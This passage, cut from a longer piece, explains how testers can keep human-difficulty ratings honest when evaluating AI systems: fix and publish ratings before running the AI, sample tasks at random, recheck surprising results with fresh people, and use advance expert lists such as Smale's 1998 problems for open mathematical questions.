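In the second row, "AI solves only easy tasks" is true because the observer has moved every exception. In the third, the AI looks much less reliable on easy tasks because the observer has added 15 failures to them. Testers can prevent both by fixing the ratings first:

1. Choose whose difficulty to measure and what counts as easy, such as success by at least 90% of adults within two minutes.
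2. Give the tasks to people from that group before running the AI, or have experts rate them without seeing any AI results.
3. Publish the ratings, or lodge a dated copy with someone else.
4. Draw tasks at random from each level, run the AI and report every result under its original rating.

Checking whether most people in a group can do an everyday task doesn't take many testers. If only half of the group could do it, the chance that 18 or more of 20 randomly chosen members would succeed is about one in 5,000. So 18 successes are strong evidence that most of the group can do the task, though not that 90% can.

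A rating made in advance can still be wrong. If an AI solves nearly everything that people rated hard, the ratings may have been poor. The tester should then report the original result and give the tasks to new people who haven't seen the answers. If they also find the tasks hard, the AI's success is evidence of its ability. If they don't, the tester can correct the ratings for the next test.

Nobody can measure a human success rate on an open mathematical problem, because no person has solved it. The best substitutes are a count of serious published attempts, or experts' estimates of the chance that someone will solve the problem within a set period, such as five years. Experts should estimate separately how hard a solution would be to find and to check. The Jacobian conjecture had something like an advance rating, because the mathematician Stephen Smale included it in his 1998 list of 18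 problems for the next century. He chose problems for their importance as well as their difficulty, but his list is still better evidence of difficulty than an opinion formed after July 2026, when anyone could look up the answer.
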